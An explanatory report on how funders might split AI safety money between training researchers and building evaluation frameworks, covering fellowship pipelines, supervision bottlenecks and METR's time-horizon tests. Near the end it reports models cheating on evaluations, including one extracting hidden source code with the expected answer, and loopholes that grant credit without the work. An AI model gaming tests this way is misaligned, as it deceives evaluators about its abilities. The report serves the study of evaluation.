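# Dividing AI safety funding between training researchers and building evaluation frameworks

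## What a funder buys with each kind of spending

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People may misuse a system, for instance to mount a cyberattack, or a system may behave in ways its developer never intended. Philanthropic foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work, and each must choose what to fund.

A foundation with a fixed sum might be weighing two proposals. One would bring a dozen recent graduates into the field as research fellows for a few months, each working under an experienced researcher. The other would pay a team to write tests of whether an AI system can break into computer networks, and a procedure specifying who runs the tests, on which version of the system, and what happens after a worrying result. The fellowship would produce people who can move on to problems nobody has thought of yet, while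 the tests could be reused on later systems by others who know how to run them and read the results.

### The people

Money for training can produce quite different people, and a funder cannot swap one kind for another at will.

Fellowships usually produce junior researchers, who write code and run experiments, mostly within a research programme that someone else set up. MATS Research, which runs one of the field's fellowship programmes, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations strongly preferred people who can carry out experiments quickly on an existing agenda. They also wanted recruits who need very little supervision, which is hard to expect of a beginner.

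Senior researchers decide what is worth working on and direct the juniors. Interviewees called this skill "research taste", which means picking promising questions, cutting them down to a workable size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Senior researchers' time limits the field's supervision capacity, the number of juniors they can direct before quality suffers, and interviewees said this capacity was already scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its own hiring, points out that a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher. A funder who wants more supervision could therefore pay for managers directly instead of waiting for this year's fellows to grow into the role.

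A third-party assessor is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that tests its systems or checks its safety claims. Unlike a researcher, an assessor has to reach a conclusion about a particular system and stand behind it, and the job takes broader skills. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the industry that checks whether AI systems are trustworthy, drew on research with the Alan Turing Institute into what AI auditors need to know. That research found that all audit roles required knowledge of risks, regulation and the relevant sector. Auditors of a company's governance relied more on leadership and strategy, while technical auditors needed a deeper understanding of complex AI systems.

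*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies with the most capable models. It calls for audit teams that also include specialists in fields such as bioweapons and cybersecurity. Auditors should be free of commercial influence, it argues, with a waiting period for anyone who moves between a company and an auditor. By that standard, a fellow who finishes the programme and joins an AI company's safety team may do excellent work there but does not add to the supply of independent assessors.

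Research and assessment also depend on people who do neither, such as operations staff and grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that senior operations roles are among the hardest to fill, and an unfilled one can stop an organisation from taking on more researchers.

### The frameworks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any activity that measures the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An evaluation framework is everything that lets people judge systems consistently, and a grant for "evaluations" might pay for any part of it.

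The most familiar part is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, relies heavily on "Capture the Flag" challenges from computer security. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer, and the AI system has to find it. A fixed set of these challenges, scored by the number of flags found, is a benchmark.

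A test procedure governs how and when people use such tests. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one the institute was piloting. Staff run automated tests first, and have results and a report within a week or two. If these suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large jump, or a concerning result from the hand-probing, leads to several weeks of work by outside experts, who try to draw harmful help out of the model, and sometimes to trials that measure how much the model helps real people with a task. The team writes down its methods and drafts the report before it gets access to the model, so that deadline pressure does not shape the analysis.

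Evaluation infrastructure is the computing power, software, secure facilities and model access that evaluations need. One example is Inspect, software that the Institute uses to write its tests and has made free for anyone to use.

A standard is a published specification of how to do or measure something, agreed by a recognised body or group. One standard, AEF-1, covers what outsiders need to know about an assessment: who carried it out, its scope, the limits on the assessor's access and any constraints on publication. Standards of this kind contain no test, and an assessor could satisfy AEF-1 while running a poor test.

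Of these kinds of spending, accreditation is the furthest removed from the model. It is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to carry out a given kind of assessment. UKAS (2025), Britain's national accreditation service, has been assessing organisations that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within a company. These certifiers check a company's management system, so a certificate is evidence about how the company is run and only indirect evidence about what its model can do.

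The term "accreditation" is also used inconsistently. The UK government uses it only for organisations, and uses "certification" or "registration" for individuals. Brundage and colleagues would accredit individuals too, with a basic tier and specialist endorsements. Accreditation under their scheme is partly a training programme, which makes it hard to separate spending on people from spending on frameworks.

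### Who decides, and what only they can do

Philanthropic funders can pay assessors who would lose credibility if they took money from the companies they test. The best-known case is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it says independent funding lets it choose its own research directions. Philanthropists can also fund dull but useful work that no customer will pay for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they help fund regular public reports on the amount and quality of auditing capacity. However, a foundation cannot require any company to have its systems tested.

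Governments can write law, make an audit a condition of selling to the state, and protect good-faith testers from lawsuits. They also hold secret information about who might attempt an attack and how, which the AI Security Institute regards as a particular strength of state evaluators in national security work. But legal power does not give a government technical ability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information, and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying that companies comply.

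According to the AI Security Institute, a serious test needs a version of the model without its trained-in refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and conversations with the company's own evaluators. AI companies control this access, and no outside funder can buy it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on whether AI is starting to speed up its own development, Rodriguez says that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three models more capable than any the public had seen. She adds that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research explained about 80% of a recent speed-up in its progress, but Anthropic cut most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for it more than METR considers ideal.

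Evaluators also need enough people to use the access they are given. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security professionals. Several were delighted. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but called it a pilot, because six people reading an entire company's internal reports would spend most of their time just keeping up. His view is based on experience of security audits elsewhere, not on inspecting METR's work, but it is hard to dispute that six people are too few for that much reading.

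### Where the two budgets overlap

The foundation's two proposals are less opposed than they look, because a good deal of the money in the test proposal would go to people. Experts would write the questions and marking schemes, other experts would try to break the model's safeguards, engineers would build the environment in which it runs, and someone would interpret the scores.

A donor who gives to METR to get better tests is mostly paying researchers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation that is funded mainly by philanthropy and gets free computing credits from the big AI companies in return for helping to test their models. Because much of its computing is free, salaries presumably make up most of what donors cover. Those salaries are high because METR recruits from the same pool as the companies, and it advertises base salaries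 on its careers page that are competitive with those of the top AI labs.

Computing can cost more than salaries when a group tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. These tests need a lot of computing, and few testers get it free. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiled the costs of running agent benchmarks and found that a single full run of some benchmarks could cost more than $1,000. Small choices in the software around the model could multiply the bill tenfold, and spending more did not reliably give better results. For a university group that wants to repeat a test many times, the cost of computing may well decide whether the work happens.

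Spending on evaluations also trains people, because they learn the work by building and running tests. British assurance firms told the government that they train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, and they think many graduate students and other academics could do the work with only supplementary training. METR's test developers have also contributed to AEF-1 and another reporting standard, STREAM, so paying the same staff has produced tests, written standards and experienced people.

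Building evaluations does not automatically train researchers. If the foundation's test proposal is staffed by four veterans who deliver a finished suite and leave, it will train nobody. Including two beginners on the team would slow the work at first but make it part of a training programme. A funder can therefore learn more about whether a grant will train people from the list of who will do the work than from the budget heading.

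### Bottlenecks, complements and substitutes

A small example illustrates the terms economists use for how such inputs combine. Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot gives usable help with a dangerous biological procedure. The team's computers collect a thousand of the chatbot's answers overnight, and a biologist then reads and marks fifty a day.

The biologist is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage currently limits output. Doubling the number of computers would only produce more unread answers. Computing and expert time are complements here, which means that having more of one makes the other more useful. A second biologist would be worth a great deal to this team because it already has a backlog of unread answers.

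If the team writes a program to mark the answers, the program and the biologist's marking hours are substitutes, since more of one lets the team manage with less of the other. Automatic marking saves many hours of routine reading but still requires a smaller amount of very good judgement. At the AI Security Institute, which uses this kind of marking, domain experts write the marking scheme, and the Institute adjusts the program against human experts' scores.

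Fellows and test suites are mainly complements, because it takes competent people to interpret a suite's results, and those people have little to work on without tests or access to models. But both are funded from the same budget, so the foundation still has to decide how to divide it, even when everyone agrees that both are necessary.

A funder still has to know which input is scarce now. At METR, it seems to be experienced people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays a September 2026 interview in which METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, she called growing the team the central constraint on METR's work, but added that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, given what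 AI companies pay. So more money might ease even a shortage of people, partly by drawing them away from the companies. METR is also a single, unusually prominent organisation, so its experience may not be typical. Assurance firms in Britain report a shortage of skills too, but they also complain that clients will not give them enough access to their systems, a problem that training more fellows would not solve.

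The funder also needs to know whether researchers or evaluation frameworks take longer to produce, because work on the slower one has to start earlier. Training researchers can be faster, because a fellowship lasts months, while Brundage and colleagues observe that traditional standards take years to update, in a field where the systems change within months. The comparison depends on whether "framework" means a set of tasks or an agreed rule, and on whether "researchers" means fellows or people who can supervise them.

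Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A foundation that regrets funding a training cohort can fund a smaller one next year. An official certificate is harder to withdraw, because firms pay to obtain it and customers learn to ask for it. When the UK government compared ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, it worried that certifying assurance processes might suggest a consensus that does not yet exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improved. It chose to start with people, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs, but judged that creating a regulated profession might be premature.

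## How safety researchers are trained and where the pipeline narrows

A newcomer to safety research usually takes an introductory course, wins a place on a fellowship, and then looks for a first job under someone more experienced. Some years later they may be choosing research questions and supervising others. Funders can pay for any of these stages, but if one already produces more people than the next can take, giving it more money mostly makes people wait longer to move on.

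### From a course to a fellowship

People come to the field from many careers. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and switched in 2025 after courses from BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. Others go through SPAR, which pairs part-time researchers with mentors, or ARENA, a technical bootcamp, before applying for a full-time fellowship. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that only 12.4% listed an earlier one. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to leave junior programmes off their profiles.

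A MATS fellowship starts with 12 weeks of research under a mentor. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a dedicated research manager.

That summer 2,203 people applied to MATS. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of the program's admissions data, shows where they dropped out. A first screen by a language model let 1,991 through. A language model also scored applicants' research, technical and soft skills, and those scores cut the pool to 804. They then applied to particular mentors, who invited 519 to a work test or interview and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants.

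Applying also takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an unsuccessful applicant, logged 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on who counts as an applicant. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to its post *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The 2025 rate is about 7% among people who finished every stage of the application. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many research fellowships below 3%, citing its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the staff of one programme, estimates a 3.5% rate for that programme and calls rates under 5% very common.

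These rates also make the field look more closed than it is, because they are calculated per application and many people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to five fellowships, each with a 3% acceptance rate, would have about a 14% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The decisions are correlated because the programmes select for similar things, so a strong candidate's chances are better than that and a weak candidate's are worse.

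Despite the rejections, the field trains many people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research fellowships in 2026, but it does not show how it reached that total, which may count some people twice. MATS, with about 120 fellows in a cohort, is unusually prestigious and accounts for a small part of the total, but most of the detailed evidence about fellowships comes from it.

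### From a fellowship to a first job

The most quoted figure on what fellows do after training comes from MATS. In an announcement of its summer 2026 programme, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded startups in the field. In another post about the same programme, it leaves out the graduation date and says "about 80% of alumni". The date matters because those earlier graduates were looking for work before the field was turning out 2,000 fellows a year.

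Clay also estimated about 80% for his nine fellowships. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged the profiles by eye, with some help from AI tools. His sample includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field disappointed may well have omitted it.

It is also hard to say who counts as working in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 study, listed an alumnus whose job was "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which combines safety work with making models more capable. Clay estimated that 4.5% of his sample, around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

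People who stay in the field don't necessarily have jobs in it. Clay found that 11.1% of his sample went on to a further fellowship, and at ERA, one of the nine, the figure was 20.2%. This may be harmless, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three, but it means that one person can take up two training places on the way to one job. We also can't tell from a retention rate what the training added without knowing how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

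MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in 2025 about what they gained from the program. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports the answers and warns that alumni chose whether to respond, and that successful ones were more likely to. Thirty-two said MATS had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 named professional connections, and 21 named a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits help a person get hired but add less to what the field can do, because a better reference partly just moves one candidate ahead of another.

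### Why employers take so few beginners

One explanation, based on 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, is that organisations short of supervision capacity hire people who can already work alone because they cannot train anyone. They rely on references from researchers whose judgement they know, since a bad hire would need supervision they cannot provide. Professors' references carry little weight because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

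Fellowships let a mentor watch someone work, but interviewees said that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow who did well under close direction could have managed without it.

The study summarises one interviewer's impressions and does not count how many people held each view. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews concerned governance work. MATS also runs on donations and asked for them at the end of the write-up, although the finding that the field has plenty of juniors is awkward for a fellowship provider to publish. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about supervisors, but it relies on the MATS interviews and so adds little independent evidence.

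METR's trouble hiring is better evidence, because METR has the money to hire. When Barnes described the problem to Business Insider, METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. It has since secured about $71 million in commitments. Even if all 35 people earned the top advertised salary, payroll would be about $17.6 million a year, which the new commitments alone could cover for four years. An earlier profile in The Indian Express gave METR 30 staff, which suggests it has been growing, though slowly.

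Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes as saying that METR was struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments requested and to build benchmarks fast enough.

METR's best-paid vacancies offer about what Anthropic will pay an accomplished newcomer to retrain. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. It pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 and does not require a background in machine learning. When METR hires an experienced safety researcher, another safety team usually loses one. Training more beginners would help METR eventually, but few people straight out of a fellowship could fill its best-paid vacancies now.

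### Other explanations for the queue

Good candidates fail to find work partly because there are too few supervisors, but also because of internal headcount rules. Some of the larger organisations that MATS interviewed had people free to manage new staff but could not hire under these rules, so more supervisors would have made no difference there.

MATS also turns away would-be mentors. It accepted all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme, so a general shortage of people willing to supervise seems unlikely. Suitable supervisors could still be scarce, because mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks with a research manager's help is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee, and some of the applicants may not have been good enough. Accepted mentors also take few fellows each, with about 100 mentors for the 120 fellows in a cohort. *MATS mentor selection* describes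 one round in which some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS ended up with 77 fellows instead of the 80 it wanted.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite the number of applications they receive. Either the rejected applicants are not good enough or the programmes cannot tell which of them are.

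There is decent evidence that selectors often cannot tell which applicants will do well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A high score on CodeSignal, a programming test, made admission more likely in three cohorts but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The comparison covers only people who were admitted, all of whom had passed the other selection stages, which weakens any correlation. Even so, an organisation that rejects 94% of its applicants on evidence like this is surely turning away some who would have done well.

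The same ratings are relevant to whether a bigger pool of applicants produces better fellows. MATS says in its post on its rising bar that mentor ratings have consistently gone up. *MATS fellow selection* finds them flat, with an average between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. Mentors may have become harder to impress as fellows improved, in which case both accounts could be right. But the flat ratings don't support the idea that attracting more applicants has raised the quality of fellows.

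### The shortage of generalists

The field also lacks "generalists", its term for people who run operations, manage programmes or organise training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that a vacancy for a generalist can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom suit the employer. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme and talent managers who know it, and for senior posts they want long experience as well. The candidates tend to be either committed beginners or experienced managers with no particular interest in AI safety.

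Most fellowships select for research skill, so they do little to help generalists. Generalists miss the usual way to gain contacts and prove commitment, and often have to rely on already knowing someone. Grantmakers are also scarce.

Two readers of the review questioned its claim that there are almost no pools of people outside AI safety with experience of building a field. The author told one of them that such people exist but that there is no obvious community to recruit them from. The other reader pointed to environmental and labour movements, which have done this work for decades, and suggested that safety organisations were perhaps looking in the wrong places. If so, a good recruiter might relieve part of this shortage faster than a new training programme.

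The evidence on generalists is thin. The review's author had been in the field for four months and drew partly on five unpublished interviews with operations staff. Still, the lack of a head of operations can delay several research hires, and to outsiders that would look just like a shortage of researchers.

### How fast the number of supervisors can grow

A simple model helps to compare these explanations. Suppose that each senior researcher supervises *r* juniors, that training takes *D* years, that a share *p* of juniors become supervisors themselves, and that a fraction *a* of the seniors leave each year. About one in *D* of the juniors finishes each year, so each senior produces *pr*/*D* new supervisors a year. The number of seniors then grows each year at a rate of about

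*pr*/*D* − *a*

Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers, each supervising three juniors. Training takes three years, 30% of juniors who finish become supervisors, and 10% of seniors leave every year. Of the 300 juniors, 100 finish in a year and 30 of those become supervisors, while ten seniors leave. The field therefore has 120 seniors the following year, and at that 20% growth rate the number doubles in 3.8 years.

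| Change to the example | Yearly growth in seniors | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Training takes two years | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Each senior supervises four juniors | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 5% of seniors leave each year | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 10% of juniors become supervisors | 0% | never |
| Each senior supervises one junior | 0% | never |
| Twice as many people apply | 20% | 3.8 years |

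The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. As long as every senior has a full team, more applicants just means more rejections. A bigger pool could still raise *p* if programmes used it to pick juniors who were more likely to become supervisors, but the MATS data suggest that programmes are not very good at picking them.

All these inputs are illustrative, and *p* is the least certain. The closest published figure is that 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded startups, which measures something different because many people supervise without founding anything. If *p* were as low as 10%, the field would only replace the supervisors it loses.

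The formula also overstates growth because it ignores the time new cohorts take to mature. In a growing field most juniors are recent recruits, so fewer than a third of them finish a three-year training in any given year. With that delay included and every senior's team kept full, the field in the example eventually grows about 15% a year and doubles in nearly five years. With two-year training, it grows about 28% a year and doubles in just under three years.

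Supervising more juniors only helps if each junior still gets enough attention. If seniors went from supervising an average of three juniors to four and a half, and the share of juniors who became supervisors fell from 30% to 20% as a result, the seniors would produce no more new supervisors than before.

In the model's example, each senior has room for one new junior a year. At that rate, if 80% of the 2,000 fellows in current fellowships stayed in the field and each needed a supervised post, it would take 1,600 seniors to absorb a single year's graduates. It is hard to say how far short the field is, because the latest good estimate of its size that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* could find dates from 2023. Some fellows will work independently or join companies with plenty of managers, and the old 80% retention rate is a poor guide for a group this large.

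### What AI tools do to junior jobs

The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI tools take over more of the work of coding and running experiments. They had already noticed that experienced engineers got more out of the tools because they could spot and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accepted whatever the tool produced, and someone had to rewrite it later.

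This is a forecast from employers, and when a reader asked, MATS said it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring had held up. METR's recent tests fit the general picture. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at work such as coding but were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. So models can already do much of what a junior researcher does in the first year or two, while the skills that make a good supervisor remain scarce, though that may not hold for long at the speed models are improving.

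Juniors learn to supervise partly by doing the work that employers now expect to hand to machines. An organisation may be right to replace two of its three juniors with AI tools, but if every organisation did so, each senior in the example would supervise one junior and the number of seniors would stop growing. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since the people it trains may leave to work elsewhere. Philanthropists therefore have a reason to fund some junior posts even when employers say they do not need them, provided the posts teach judgement and include supervision. This reason is weaker if AI systems soon take over much of safety research.

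### Where more money would help

Research managers are probably the best thing to fund. They can take over project planning, regular check-ins and much of the coaching, so a senior researcher can supervise more people without neglecting them. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, and the former baseball analyst at MATS became a research manager within about a year of changing careers. In the example, if managers let each senior researcher supervise four and a half juniors equally well, that would help as much as cutting the training from three years to two. No one has published a figure for how much a manager adds, but a funder could find out fairly cheaply by paying for managers in some teams and comparing those teams with others.

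Mid-career entry adds senior people directly. Ten extra arrivals in the example's first year would bring the total to 130 instead of 120, and each could start training others much sooner than a graduate could. Anthropic's residency lasts between six weeks and six months, and a physics professor may not be ready to supervise safety research well after six weeks. Residents also need mentors, so they use up some supervision before they provide any. Few foundations could match Anthropic's pay across a whole programme, but foundations could target skills that are in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found strong demand and very few training programmes in security, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

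Longer placements would give juniors more practice at working independently and give employers better evidence of who can do it. They would also require more money and more of mentors' time, since a mentor who spends six months with one fellow cannot take on a second after three. The gain depends on whether the extra months produce more people who can work without close direction, which seems plausible given what interviewees said about three-month projects. Some interviewees instead asked for four-week work trials, which would not train anyone but would help employers choose better by letting them try out four or five times as many candidates.

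Donors can also fund operations staff where a vacancy in operations keeps a team from hiring, but they cannot change headcount rules inside a large company.

While supervisors are scarce, more introductory courses, publicity and entry-level research fellowships will mostly increase the number of people waiting for supervision. In November 2026, Rodriguez urged everyone who could to move into AI safety, arguing in *It's still up to us in 2027* that 2027 may be the last year they can make a difference. If she is right about the timing, most beginners who follow her advice will not finish training in time to supervise anyone. Experienced managers and security engineers could be useful much sooner.

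A longer queue also takes up more of applicants' time, which does not appear in any budget. If 2,000 unsuccessful applicants to one programme each spent ten hours applying, less than half of what yeedrag spent, together they would spend the equivalent of more than ten years of full-time work.

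## What it takes to build an evaluation and keep it valid

The shortage of experienced people also slows the building of tests. Depending on the step, a team may instead be short of computing power, access to models or time. Suppose the foundation funds its test proposal, and a team sets out to measure whether an AI system can break into computer networks.

Much of the best public evidence on building evaluations and keeping them valid comes from METR's time-horizon tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, and METR has since enlarged the collection twice.

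### Deciding what to measure

The team first has to decide which harm it is worried about and how an AI system could contribute to it, which the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling. For the network test, the team would work out who might attack, what they can already do without AI, and which step currently stops them. It should also decide in advance what score would be worrying, because otherwise a company and its critics can interpret the same result in opposite ways. This work takes very little computing power but a lot of expert time. It often draws on secret information about attackers, which a foundation may be unable to buy.

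Next the team defines the property it will measure. At this point it can easily lose construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. The team also cannot test a model by letting it attack a real hospital. It has to use a stand-in, and specialists have to judge whether success on the stand-in would carry over to a real target, so expert judgement limits this step too.

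### Writing tasks and timing people

METR wants its tasks to be self-contained, with a clear definition of success that a program can check, but many still need repair. When METR released version 1.1 of its collection in January 2026, ten months after the original, it had removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed another 53, which together make up 40% of the tasks (METR, 2026). The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work.

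A shortage of experts limits this step, and AI tools have not yet eased it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 29% of jobs that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, compared with 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, but Newsroom America reports that the staff now rate the best attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The shortage of task writers may therefore ease fairly soon.

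A funder can also buy tasks from outside. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields. The tasks were written by 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Buying tasks avoids the labour shortage but poses some risk to validity, because the same firms may have sold similar material for training the models being tested.

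Most tests also need a human comparison, and METR's measure depends entirely on one. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Three attempts at each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $480,000. A large foundation could afford that but would have more trouble finding the programmers, because 160 hours is a month of full-time work and many of them would have to quit their jobs. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it uses estimates for the rest. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years of work.

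The problem gets worse quickly because the length of task that models can do has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold in a year. A team that needs 160-hour tasks now would need 1,280-hour tasks next year. At $50 an hour, each attempt would cost $64,000 and take eight months. The length of task that models can do would have doubled twice more by then, so the comparison would come too late to be useful, however much the team spent.

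### Running the models

The team needs software to give the model its tools, record what it does and score the result, which is easy for capture-the-flag tasks. METR wrote its own software, Vivaria, in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect, which is free and made by the AI Security Institute. When METR ran its original tasks in both, OpenAI's o3 had an estimated time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. The estimates are imprecise enough that most of these differences could be noise, but o3 did score significantly better in Vivaria. The main cost of this step is engineers' time, and Inspect saves a new team much of it.

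A model may also do badly because nobody has set it up properly. To draw out its full ability, evaluators try different prompts, tools and surrounding software, and sometimes train the model further. They do this work, called elicitation, on a separate set of tasks, because tuning the setup on the final test would inflate the score.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs, so the process takes at least one or two weeks. METR gets much of its computing free. On GDPx, the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $51.41 per task on average, so a team paying that price for 1,000 runs would spend over $51,000.

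Limited access is the main constraint on testing unreleased models. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. The network team would also need a version of the model without its safety filters, because otherwise they could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Tamindir reports that filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on GDPx. Tamindir also reports that Astra moves from third place to first if the three fields where filters intervened are left out.

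### Checking for errors, cheating and leaked answers

Even widely used benchmarks contain many errors. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years the standard general-knowledge test for language models, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark.

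SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI has found faults in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, too.

These faults can stay hidden for a long time, because a broken problem looks like a hard one until models solve nearly all the others. A benchmark therefore needs some of its most careful checking near the end of its useful life, when funders may have lost interest in it.

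Leaked answers are harder to deal with, since nobody can remove them from a model that has already trained on them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, have public solutions.

Models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating that a single number would have meant little. Programs can flag suspicious runs, but several people then have to check them, so expert labour is again the limit.

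### What METR's time horizon can show

METR turns its results into a time horizon by fitting a curve. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

Here *a* reflects the model's general strength, and *b* reflects how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length *t* at which *P* is one half, which happens when *b* log *t* equals *a*.

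METR's curve has only two parameters, so a few unusual tasks can shift the estimated time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours. That range had only six samples, most of them from capture-the-flag contests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

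Witkin also objects to the human times. METR recruited mainly through its staff's own contacts, got about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. Its speed bonuses would have offset some of that. If everyone worked 30% too slowly, every horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which outsiders cannot check without METR's data.

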